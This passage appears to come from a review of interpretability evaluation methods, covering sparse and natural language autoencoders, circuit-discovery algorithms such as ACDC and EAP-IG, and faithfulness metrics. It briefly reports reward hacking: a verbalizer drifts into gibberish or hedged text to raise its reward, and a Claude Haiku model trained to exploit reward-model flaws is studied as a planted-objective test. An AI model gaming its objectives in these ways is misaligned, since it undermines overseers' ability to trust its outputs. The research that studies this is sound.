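The reconstruction error that sparse autoencoders minimize is a vector form of the same test. It compares the model's whole activation vector *h* with the vector *ĥ* rebuilt from a short list of features, instead of comparing one feature's real and predicted activity. Researchers often report the result as explained variance, which *SynthSAEBench* (2026) defines in the usual way:

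explained variance = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

E denotes an average over many activations, and *h̄* is their mean. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the mean.

Better reconstruction doesn't reliably bring better features. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and compared them on eight measures. The Matryoshka design, which learns features at several levels of generality, was somewhat worse at reconstruction than the leading designs but the best at separating concepts. A search that optimized only reconstruction would have rejected it. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and a detection-style activation score but made most designs worse at separating concepts.

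In 2026, a team at Anthropic replaced the list of features with English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started from two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer *V*, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor *R*, turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Training minimizes

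E‖*h* − *R*(*t*)‖², where *t* is a text that *V* writes for *h*

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller reconstruction error. For three Claude models, explained variance reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while explained variance went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, and by penalizing the verbalizer for drifting from that style. With these constraints, five tests with known answers showed that the text became more informative during training, though some gains were small. On one test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The share of false claims about the input stayed roughly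 flat, and writing quality declined. Deleting a true claim increased reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so reconstruction error can't reliably identify false claims.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed 12 training runs on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Scores on every test improved over the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the text became less useful for identifying how the model had solved a maths problem or when a passage of prose was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the verbalizer replaced these facts with details that helped more with rebuilding the vector. Adding a reward for true claims in a final 50 steps made the text more accurate, but using that reward throughout training made the text vague and hedged, which is a way of gaming the new objective.

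Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the criterion itself. They argue that successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A library's shelf mark likewise identifies a book without describing its contents. One of their examples is a text that describes the model as believing it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such texts became rarer when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same would happen if the activation encoded only the prompt's artificial style.

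Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the content of the text matters. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the text to say "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This supports the claim that the model was planning a rhyme, but the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score.

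### Checks against known answers

Reconstruction has had a direct check on artificial data, where researchers choose the true features themselves. *SynthSAEBench* pairs each learned direction *w* with a true direction *d* and averages how well the *n* pairs line up:

recovery = (1/*n*) Σ |*w* · *d*|

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well whether it finds the true features or misses almost all of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 true features in a 100-dimensional space. Three sparse autoencoder designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one setting.

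Simulation, detection and fuzzing have not been checked against known features, because artificial activations come with no text for a scorer to read. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) leaves automated interpretability scores out of its comparison with known features for this reason. The closest test on known functions is *FIND*, where vague descriptions passed a multiple-choice test that resembles detection. Compiled models such as Tracr's would allow a stricter test, since we know from the program what each component computes. But Paulo et al. and He et al. used only features from ordinary trained models, and nobody knows the correct descriptions of those features.

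*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, reports a discouraging result from an ordinary model, GPT-2 XL. It tested whether each neuron was active on all the text that fitted GPT-4's description of it and on no other text. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

The best check so far for natural language autoencoders uses a planted fact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. The verbalizer's text sometimes named the study, even though the study was absent from the autoencoder's training data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model,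 so the name may have come from the verbalizer's own weights instead of the activation.

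## Scoring a component by its effect on the output

A component can track a concept without affecting the model's answer. Suppose a head in GPT-2 small is active at every repeated name. The description "a name that has already appeared" would get a high activation score, but if no later component reads the head's output, the head plays no part in producing "Mary". An experimenter can test this by ablating the head and checking whether the logit difference changes.

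The main argument for using causal effect as an objective is that an explanation should cover what a component does, and correlation can't separate a component that affects the answer from one that is merely active at the same time. This matters for changing a model's behaviour, because amplifying or removing a component works only if the model uses it. Paulo and colleagues also cite arguments that causal evidence is more likely than correlation to hold up on new kinds of data.

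### ACDC: testing one connection at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC to automate ablation experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. The user supplies prompts that show the behaviour being studied, an altered version of each prompt, and a threshold τ. ACDC runs the model on the altered prompts and saves the activations. Then, working backwards from the output, it replaces the signal on each connection in turn with the saved one. If this increases the distance between the circuit's output and the full model's by less than τ, ACDC deletes the connection. Otherwise, it restores the connection.

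The usual distance is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*t*) log [*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)]

The sum runs over every token *t* in the vocabulary, *p* gives the full model's probabilities and *q* gives the circuit's. The divergence is 0 if the two are identical. If *G* is the full model and *H* is what remains of it so far, ACDC deletes a connection *e* when

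*D*(*G*‖*H* without *e*) − *D*(*G*‖*H*) < τ

For example, suppose τ is 0.05 and the current divergence is 0.20. ACDC removes a connection if doing so raises the divergence to 0.22, but keeps the next one if removing it would raise the divergence from 0.22 to 0.31. Deletions are permanent, so ACDC tests most connections in a model that is already missing others, and the order of the tests can affect the result.

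In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On indirect object identification, one run kept nine heads, all from the published circuit. Another run with a much lower threshold kept 443 connections, including some to heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented. Those heads could be false positives or parts of the circuit.

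### Estimating the effect from gradients

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every connection. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the experiments with an estimate, edge attribution patching (EAP). It relies on the gradient, which is the rate at which a measure of the output, *L*, changes as a signal changes slightly:

EAP score of *e* = |(*e*\_altered − *e*\_original) · ∂*L*/∂*e*|

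Here *e* is the signal on a connection, *L* is a metric such as the logit difference, and the gradient comes from the original prompt. One run on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to score every connection. EAP then keeps the *k* connections with the highest scores.

In the toy model of the Mary sentence, one head adds 3 to the logit difference on the original prompt and −1 on the altered one. The logit difference in that model is a sum of the components' contributions, so the gradient is 1 and the score is |(−1 − 3) × 1| = 4, which is exactly the effect of resampling. In a real network, the gradient can change between the original signal and the altered one, so the score is only an estimate. Syed and colleagues compared estimated and measured effects on the docstring task, in which a small model completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27%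 of the variation in the measured effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects.

The estimate misses a swap's effect entirely where the gradient is zero. Suppose *L* = min(*z*, 1) and the swap changes *z* from 3 to 0. *L* falls from 1 to 0, but the gradient at *z* = 3 is 0, so the EAP score is 0. If *L* is the KL divergence, every connection scores 0, because the divergence is at its minimum before any swap, and its gradient there is 0.

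Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over *m* inputs that lie between the altered prompt and the original:

EAP-IG score of *e* = |(*e*\_altered − *e*\_original) · (1/*m*) Σ ∂*L*/∂*e* at *x*ₖ|

*x*ₖ = *x*\_altered + (*k*/*m*)(*x*\_original − *x*\_altered), for *k* = 1 to *m*

Each *x* is a set of embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps are enough. If *z* rises evenly from 0 to 3 in the example above, its values at the five steps are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first step and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is 0.6. That is less than the true effect of 1, but the connection no longer looks irrelevant. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes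 a second-order correction to the estimate.

### Recovery of known circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two models compiled with Tracr, one from the fraction program and one from a program that reverses a list. The table gives the AUROC for classifying connections, with the scores for three published circuits below.

| Circuit | Signals from altered prompts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction program (Tracr) | 0.679 | 1.000 |
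| List reversal (Tracr) | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 |

ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly with zero ablation but did badly on both with signals from altered prompts. (The score of 0.200 isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps between thresholds pessimistically.) One likely reason for the poor results is that a swap reveals a connection only if its signal differs between the two prompts. The third token is in third place in every prompt, so swapping a signal that carries only position changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the position information in the altered inputs because ACDC would otherwise have missed every component that depended on position alone.

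On the published circuits, replacing a component's output with zeros worked less well than replacing it with the component's output on an altered prompt. No replacement was best in every case, so it is hard to choose one when searching a new model, where there is no known circuit to check the results against.

Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on 16 InterpBench models. ACDC did significantly better than plain EAP and two versions of subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts of a model to keep. About 74% of the time, a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than one from the version that selects whole components. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG and concluded that EAP-IG is as good on these tasks, though 16 models are too few to rule out a modest gap.

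*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) finds circuits without interventions. It predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components, using a regression that sets weak links to zero. On 16 InterpBench models, its circuits were about as accurate as EAP-IG's and took far less computation to find. This counts against the claim that only interventions can find a circuit, but InterpBench makes the task easy for a regression. Training for these models pushes components outside the circuit towards a constant contribution, which leaves few misleading correlations. A large language model computes many things at once, and many of them will correlate with the answer without causing it.

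Comparisons on published circuits contradict each other. Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered the indirect object and greater-than circuits better than ACDC did, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the docstring task. *PAHQ* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.98 for ACDC and 0.71 for EAP on the indirect object circuit. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), EAP and EAP-IG each found 60% of the published heads for the same task, while ACDC found 13% and took about 50 times as long as EAP. *PAHQ* scored connections over 21 thresholds, whereas *CircuitKIT* scored whole components at a single setting. These evaluation choices seem to matter at least as much as the algorithm. EAP-IG may also need larger circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), its circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as ACDC's to reproduce the behaviour comparably well.

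### When removing a component changes nothing

A signal can matter to the model even though removing it has no effect. Take a component *B* that is on if either of its inputs, *A*₁ or *A*₂, is on:

*B* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *A*₁ − *A*₂)

ReLU is a common operation in neural networks that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. With both inputs at 1, *B* = 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. Without *A*₁, *B* = 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, and the same holds without *A*₂. Removing both gives *B* = 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so *B* acts as an OR gate. A search that tests each input by removing it alone from the intact model will drop both, and the circuit it returns won't work.

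EAP makes this mistake because ReLU is flat at −1, so both gradients are 0. ACDC drops whichever input it tests first. Removing the other input then lowers *B* from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps that connection. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer containing this gate and confirmed that ACDC kept one input, while a gradient-based ranking of components kept neither. The formula for EAP-IG suggests that it would find both. If the two inputs rise together from 0 to 1 in five steps, each input's gradient is 1 at the first two steps (0.2 and 0.4) and 0 at the other three, so each input scores 0.4.

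*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares OR gates with AND and ADDER gates. An AND gate, *B* = ReLU(*A*₁ + *A*₂ − 1), needs both inputs. An ADDER gate, *B* = *A*₁ + *A*₂, sums them. In the paper's toy model, each input equals 1 when it is on, except that *A*₂ equals 1.5 in the ADDER gate. The table gives the value of *B*.

| Gate | Both on | Only *A*₂ on | Only *A*₁ on | Both off |
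|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, noising one input changes *B* in the AND gate but not in the OR gate, and denoising one does the reverse. This matches Heimersheim and Nanda's point about pairs of heads. In the ADDER gate, either method changes *B*. ACDC and EAP normally use noising, so they miss OR gates.

Chen and colleagues address this by measuring the effect in both directions and adding the results. Their version of ACDC adds the increase in divergence from noising to the increase from denoising, and compares the total with τ. Their version of EAP adds a gradient estimate from the original prompt to one from the altered prompt. They also sort the connections by gate. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both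 belongs to an ADDER gate. The sorting works only if the two searches return circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, its extra ADDER connections look like AND connections.

They tried the remedy in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, greater-than and a grammatical agreement task. To measure completeness, they removed each circuit from the model and checked how much the behaviour suffered, since removing a complete circuit should leave nothing that can do the task. At equal sizes, from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing the noising circuits, especially for EAP. Repeated runs also agreed better. For indirect object circuits of 1,000 connections, two ACDC runs differed on about 22 fewer connections on average. Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC but improved for EAP, which had been missing OR gates entirely.

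In the indirect object circuit, the OR gates mostly joined heads that do the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while the AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs. This is consistent with the backup heads that Wang and colleagues had found. But nobody knows the true gates in GPT-2 small, so the sorting into AND and OR gates has been confirmed only in the toy model.

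Measuring in both directions can still miss dependencies. Suppose *B* is active only when at least two of its three inputs are on. If all three are on, switching one off leaves *B* active. If all three are off, switching one on leaves *B* inactive. Every single-input effect is zero in both directions, even though *B* depends on all three inputs. Testing combinations of inputs would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components.

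### Causal scores for descriptions

The same approach can test a description. Huang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's descriptions poorly predicted when GPT-2 XL's neurons are active, also ran a causal test. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron carries the named concept, so intervening on the neuron should change how the model handles that concept. Even for the descriptions that GPT-4 was most confident in, the interventions had little or no such effect. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the descriptions to control a model. It doesn't prove that the neurons are irrelevant, however, because several neurons may carry the same concept. Intervening on one of them may then change nothing, just as switching off one input to an OR gate changes nothing while another input is on.

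Paulo and colleagues turned the idea into an objective called intervention scoring. They amplify a feature while the model writes, and measure how much more probable the resulting text makes the description:

*S* = E[log *p*(*d* | text written with the feature amplified)] − E[log *p*(*d* | ordinary text)]

*p*(*d* | text) is the probability that a scorer, here Llama 3.1 8B, assigns to the description *d* after reading the text. If the scorer assigns "numbers" a probability of 1% after the ordinary text and 4% after the amplified text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4. Subtracting the log probability after the ordinary text keeps a description from scoring higher just because it is a common phrase.

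The descriptions are also based on outputs. For each feature, a language model receives ten prompts and the tokens whose probability rose most when the experimenters amplified the feature. Scoring uses text from thirty other prompts. One feature in Gemma-2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation. Its ordinary description scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing scores 0.5. One word is enough to describe the effect, but the feature is active wherever a word about reputation is likely to come next, and describing all those places would require summarizing much of what the model has learned about when people discuss reputation.

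Across features in a late layer of Gemma, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features that are hard to describe by their inputs were, on average, a little easier to describe by their outputs. Real features with their own descriptions scored higher than random features or shuffled descriptions, so the score measures something real. But scores were low throughout the early layers, where a feature affects the output only through many later steps. A low score there may reflect the feature's position more than the quality of its description.

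*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compared descriptions based on inputs with two kinds based on outputs. One kind uses the tokens that become more probable when the feature is amplified. The other applies the model's final output step directly to the feature's direction and uses the tokens that the direction favours, without amplifying the feature. Both kinds captured the feature's effect on the output better than descriptions based on inputs did. Combining input and output information gave the best results on both input and output tests, which makes sense because a feature's role includes both what activates it and what it causes.

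### Which errors a search would exploit

Flat gradients, OR gates and signals that are the same in both prompts all make a real component's score too low. The search misses the component, but trying more candidates doesn't make the error worse. OR gates are a partial exception because, if a search also rewards small circuits, dropping the spare input improves its objective, and a better search will drop it more reliably.

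Errors that make a score too high are worse than errors that make it too low, because the search selects for high scores. Intervention scoring can give too high a score when the intervention is strong enough to make the model write the same few words whatever the prompt, because those words are easy to describe. A search that could choose the strength would increase it, so Paulo and colleagues compare features only at a fixed strength, which they define as the average KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention.

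If ACDC uses logit difference as its objective, it can find a circuit that does the task better than the model the circuit is supposed to explain. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the indirect object task is about 4, but Conmy and colleagues found small circuits with logit differences above 15. A search can achieve this by deleting heads that reduce the logit difference. Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence because it penalizes overshooting the model's logit difference as well as falling short of it.

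Choosing the highest of 32,000 noisy EAP estimates will also select many connections whose effects EAP overestimates. Syed and colleagues found that running EAP first and then using ACDC to test the surviving connections recovered the docstring circuit better than EAP alone.

Conmy and colleagues tested whether searches find circuits that don't exist. They scrambled the weights of a small model so that it could no longer continue a repeated sequence, then searched it for a circuit that matched the original model's outputs. Every method got much closer to those outputs with the trained weights. But subnetwork probing and the gradient-based ranking, when they replaced activations with zeros, also made progress on the scrambled model, even though it had no such circuit. ACDC was less prone to this.

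A search that uses KL divergence and signals from altered prompts can still choose the wrong candidate. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits returned by ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a version of subnetwork probing. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL divergence matched the full model's answers on new prompts less often than the other circuit did.

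## Scoring a circuit by whether it reproduces the behaviour

ACDC and EAP score connections largely one at a time, so they can score a spare input to an OR gate as irrelevant. An experimenter can instead test the circuit as a whole by ablating everything outside it at once and checking whether what is left behaves like the full model. If a search has wrongly dropped both inputs to an OR gate, the gate turns off and the output changes, which reveals the mistake.

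Hanna and colleagues argue that passing this test justifies studying a circuit instead of the whole model. If the two behave differently, an accurate account of the circuit may be wrong about the model. The test also works on a new model because its target is the full model's output, so nobody has to know the right circuit beforehand.

Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for a circuit. It is faithful if it performs the task as well as the full model, complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant. Searches usually optimize faithfulness and size, because completeness is much harder to compute.

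### Measuring faithfulness

Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|, where *F* is the average logit difference, *M* the full model and *C* the circuit. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on their sentences, and their 26-head circuit comes within 0.46 of it, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

Later work mostly uses a normalized score, which makes tasks comparable:

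faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model.

For the Mary sentence, Hanna and colleagues ablate by patching in signals from a prompt that replaces the second "John" with a third name. GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 3.80 on the original prompts and 0.03 on the altered ones, so *m*(*M*) = 3.80 and *m*(∅) = 0.03. The table adds two hypothetical circuits.

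| What runs | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Everything ablated | 0.03 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 3.00 | 2.97 / 3.77 = 0.79 |
| Full model | 3.80 | 1 |
| Circuit B | 5.00 | 4.97 / 3.77 = 1.32 |

Circuit B scores higher than the model it is supposed to explain. ACDC's circuits can do the same when the search deletes heads that reduce the logit difference. Wang and colleagues call these negative name mover heads because they lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. A search for the model's algorithm should therefore aim for a score of 1 rather than the highest possible score.

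The altered prompts determine what a score of 0 means. In another of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, the model completes "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania", and the altered prompt names a different capital, such as Brasilia. The fully ablated model then gives the wrong country a much higher logit than the right one, with a logit difference of −6.72, against 6.12 for the full model. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 would score 6.72 / 12.84, or 0.52, on this task, but about 0 on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John".

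### Learning which connections to keep

A search can't try every subset of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, but it can make the choice gradual. Mask-learning methods give each connection a number *z* between 0 and 1, called a mask, and change the signal on that connection to

*z* × (original signal) + (1 − *z*) × (replacement signal)

A mask of 1 leaves the connection intact, and a mask of 0 ablates it. The output changes smoothly with the masks, so gradient descent can adjust all of them together to minimize

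*D*(*M*‖*C*) + λ Σ *z*

The first term is the KL divergence between the full model and the masked one. The second adds a penalty of λ for each connection kept. Subnetwork probing originally learned masks for weights or whole components, while edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns them for connections.

A final mask of 0.5 would be useless, because a circuit either contains a connection or doesn't. Edge pruning therefore draws each mask at random during training, from a distribution that favours exact zeros and ones. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, give the formulas:

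*s* = σ(⅔ log[*u* / (1 − *u*)] + log α)

*z* = min(1, max(0, 1.2*s* − 0.1))

The number *u* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, σ maps its input to the same range, and the method learns a value of α for each connection. The second line stretches the range of *s* slightly beyond 0 and 1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. If log α is 3, *z* is exactly 1 in about 71% of draws and almost never 0. If log α is −3, the proportions are reversed.

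In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson propose a variant called uniform gradient sampling, which sets most masks to 0 or 1 and draws intermediate values mainly for connections whose place in the circuit is still uncertain. On indirect object identification, it found a circuit of 385 connections with a KL divergence of 0.22 from the full model. The smallest ACDC circuit that came about as close was twice as large. This is an advantage of optimizing the whole circuit, but Mueller and colleagues could not run the method on their larger models because it needs too much memory.

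### MIB's two scores

Adding connections usually raises faithfulness, and a circuit that contains the whole model always scores 1. To compare methods fairly, Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes. If *C*ₖ is the circuit that a method builds from a fraction *k* of the connections, and *f* is its faithfulness, MIB's two scores are

CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

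with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. A method whose circuits scored 1.5 at half of all sizes and 0.5 at the other half would have a CPR of 1, the same as a perfect method, but a CMD of 0.5. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including the parts that hurt.

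Among the methods they tried, EAP-IG did best overall. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22 across models and tasks, against about 0.7 for random circuits. An open competition in 2025 then drew eight new methods from three teams, and Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, compared the results. Mondorf and colleagues entered a hybrid that averages the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample of prompts to the next. The table shows the three combinations of model and task that both teams entered. (IOI is indirect object identification.)

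| Method | CMD: GPT-2, IOI | CMD: Qwen, IOI | CMD: Qwen, multiple choice | CPR: GPT-2, IOI | CPR: Qwen, IOI | CPR: Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, figures from Arad and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, figures from Mondorf and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Hybrid | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Stable signs only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

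The hybrid clearly raised CPR, but it is doubtful that either team improved CMD on these tasks, because the two papers' scores for the same baseline on the private test set differ by about as much as the gains. The hybrid's CPR of 2.43 means that its circuits, averaged over sizes, favour the right name far more strongly than GPT-2 small does. Judged by CPR, the field is getting better at finding circuits that outperform the model, which is a different goal from explaining it.

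A method can get a CMD near 0 even if its small circuits are poor, because the formula gives every size equal weight. Circuits with at most 1% of the connections, the ones a person might hope to understand, make up about 1% of the area. If a method's circuits scored 0 at every tested size up to 1% and a perfect 1 from 2% upwards, its CMD would be only about 0.014. Hanna and colleagues looked at small circuits directly and found that EAP-IG's circuits for indirect object identification levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, on the same model for which MIB gives a CMD of 0.03.

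MIB also offers some evidence for judging connections together. One baseline measured each connection's effect exactly, by patching it alone. On indirect object identification in Qwen, circuits built from these exact effects had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for circuits built with EAP-IG, which only estimates the effects. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: the exact method is so slow that they gave it fewer examples, and the effect of ablating one connection may not predict the effect of ablating many. But uniform gradient sampling, which considers many connections at once, wasn't the best method either.

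The methods rank differently on the benchmark's one model with a known circuit. EAP with mean ablation identified the right connections better than the leading version of EAP-IG (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.71), although its CMD on GPT-2 small was ten times worse. One small model isn't enough to decide which ranking to trust, but the result gives no reason to assume that the most faithful method is also the most accurate. Researchers still use the two scores to evaluate new methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for instance, uses them to test RelP, a replacement for integrated gradients.

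### Overlap with a published circuit

Before faithfulness became the usual score, researchers often judged a search by how much its circuit overlapped with a published one. Hanna and colleagues show that a circuit can overlap heavily with the published one and still completely fail to reproduce the behaviour. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the published indirect object circuit was 0% faithful. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task was 51% faithful.

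Overlap gives every component the same weight, but some connections matter far more than others. In a subject–verb agreement task ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), EAP's circuits shared many connections with those built from exact effects, but were unfaithful until they reached 1,000 connections. The smaller circuits probably lacked one crucial connection, from the input to the first MLP. The published indirect object circuit consists only of attention heads, so overlap with it can't show that a circuit is missing an MLP.

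Comparing circuits across tasks gives a similar result. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks' prompts and found that faithfulness correlated with component overlap at 0.86 across all pairs of tasks. Much of that correlation comes from the easy cases, where circuits share almost everything or almost nothing. The circuit for naming a country from its capital and the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") overlap moderately, at 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The category circuit is 61% faithful on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit is only 20% faithful on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both numbers.

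A search that optimized overlap could therefore return a circuit that doesn't reproduce the behaviour. Measuring faithfulness reveals that failure, but only for a particular method of ablating the rest of the model.

### How the ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compares seven circuit studies and finds that no two used the same ablation procedure. The procedures differ in what they replace, what they replace it with, and at which positions in the text. The paper then uses different procedures to retest the indirect object circuit, which scored 87% in the original study.

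The score can depend on whether the experimenter ablates components or connections. Wang and colleagues proposed a set of heads and specific connections between them, but tested it by ablating only the heads outside the circuit. That leaves every connection between two included heads intact, even those the proposal omits. When the connections outside the circuit were ablated instead in the retest, keeping to the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. This test matches their proposal most closely, and it makes their circuit look less faithful because the circuit overshoots the model.

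Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than ablating only at the specified ones. The circuit also scored higher on sentences that name the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave...") than on sentences like the running example.

The score also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Their circuit's scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts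 and falling short on others.

The same paper explains part of ACDC's poor record on compiled models. Resampling misses signals that carry only position, and the fraction program has such a signal on the connection from the input to the working head. The circuit therefore needs that connection under zero ablation but not under resampling. Conmy and colleagues had scored ACDC's resampling results against the answer key for zero ablation. When the answer key matched the ablation and every method ablated connections, ACDC and two other methods recovered both compiled circuits perfectly.

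So even when the program is known, the right circuit depends on which information counts as part of the task. A researcher who wants to explain why GPT-2 small outputs a name at all needs an ablation that removes the information that a name should come next, such as zero ablation. A researcher who takes that for granted, and asks only what determines which of the names the model outputs, can use mean ablation over similar sentences. For a search, the ablation is part of the objective, and changing it can change which circuit scores highest.

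### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson reply that one choice of replacement is better than the rest. They note that replacing a signal deletes information the model was using and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. If a head's output carries the name "Mary", replacing it with the output from a sentence about Alice removes "Mary" and also passes the wrong name, "Alice", to later components. Both effects can do harm, but only harm from the deletion shows that the head's information matters.

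To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component's signal with the constant that does the least damage:

*a*\* = arg min E[*L*(*M* with the component set to *a*, *M*)]

*L* measures how far the altered model's output is from the original's, for example by KL divergence, and E is an average over prompts. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the best constant, because drawing replacements at random averages the damage that different constants do, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

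In a model that only adds, with squared error as *L*, the best constant is the mean. For the toy head that adds 3, 1 and −1 on three prompts, it would be 1. In a real network, the mean can be a signal that later components never normally receive, and the best constant can be quite different. Gradient descent finds it, starting from the mean. For the median component in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did a third as much damage on indirect object identification as mean ablation, and about a ninth as much as zero ablation.

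Optimal ablation makes small circuits look much more faithful. With 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling. The published circuits also compare better under optimal ablation. Under the other ablations, Li and Janson found smaller circuits with a divergence 84% to 85% lower than the published indirect object circuit's. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower. They take this as a sign that the older ablations were penalizing good circuits for spoofing.

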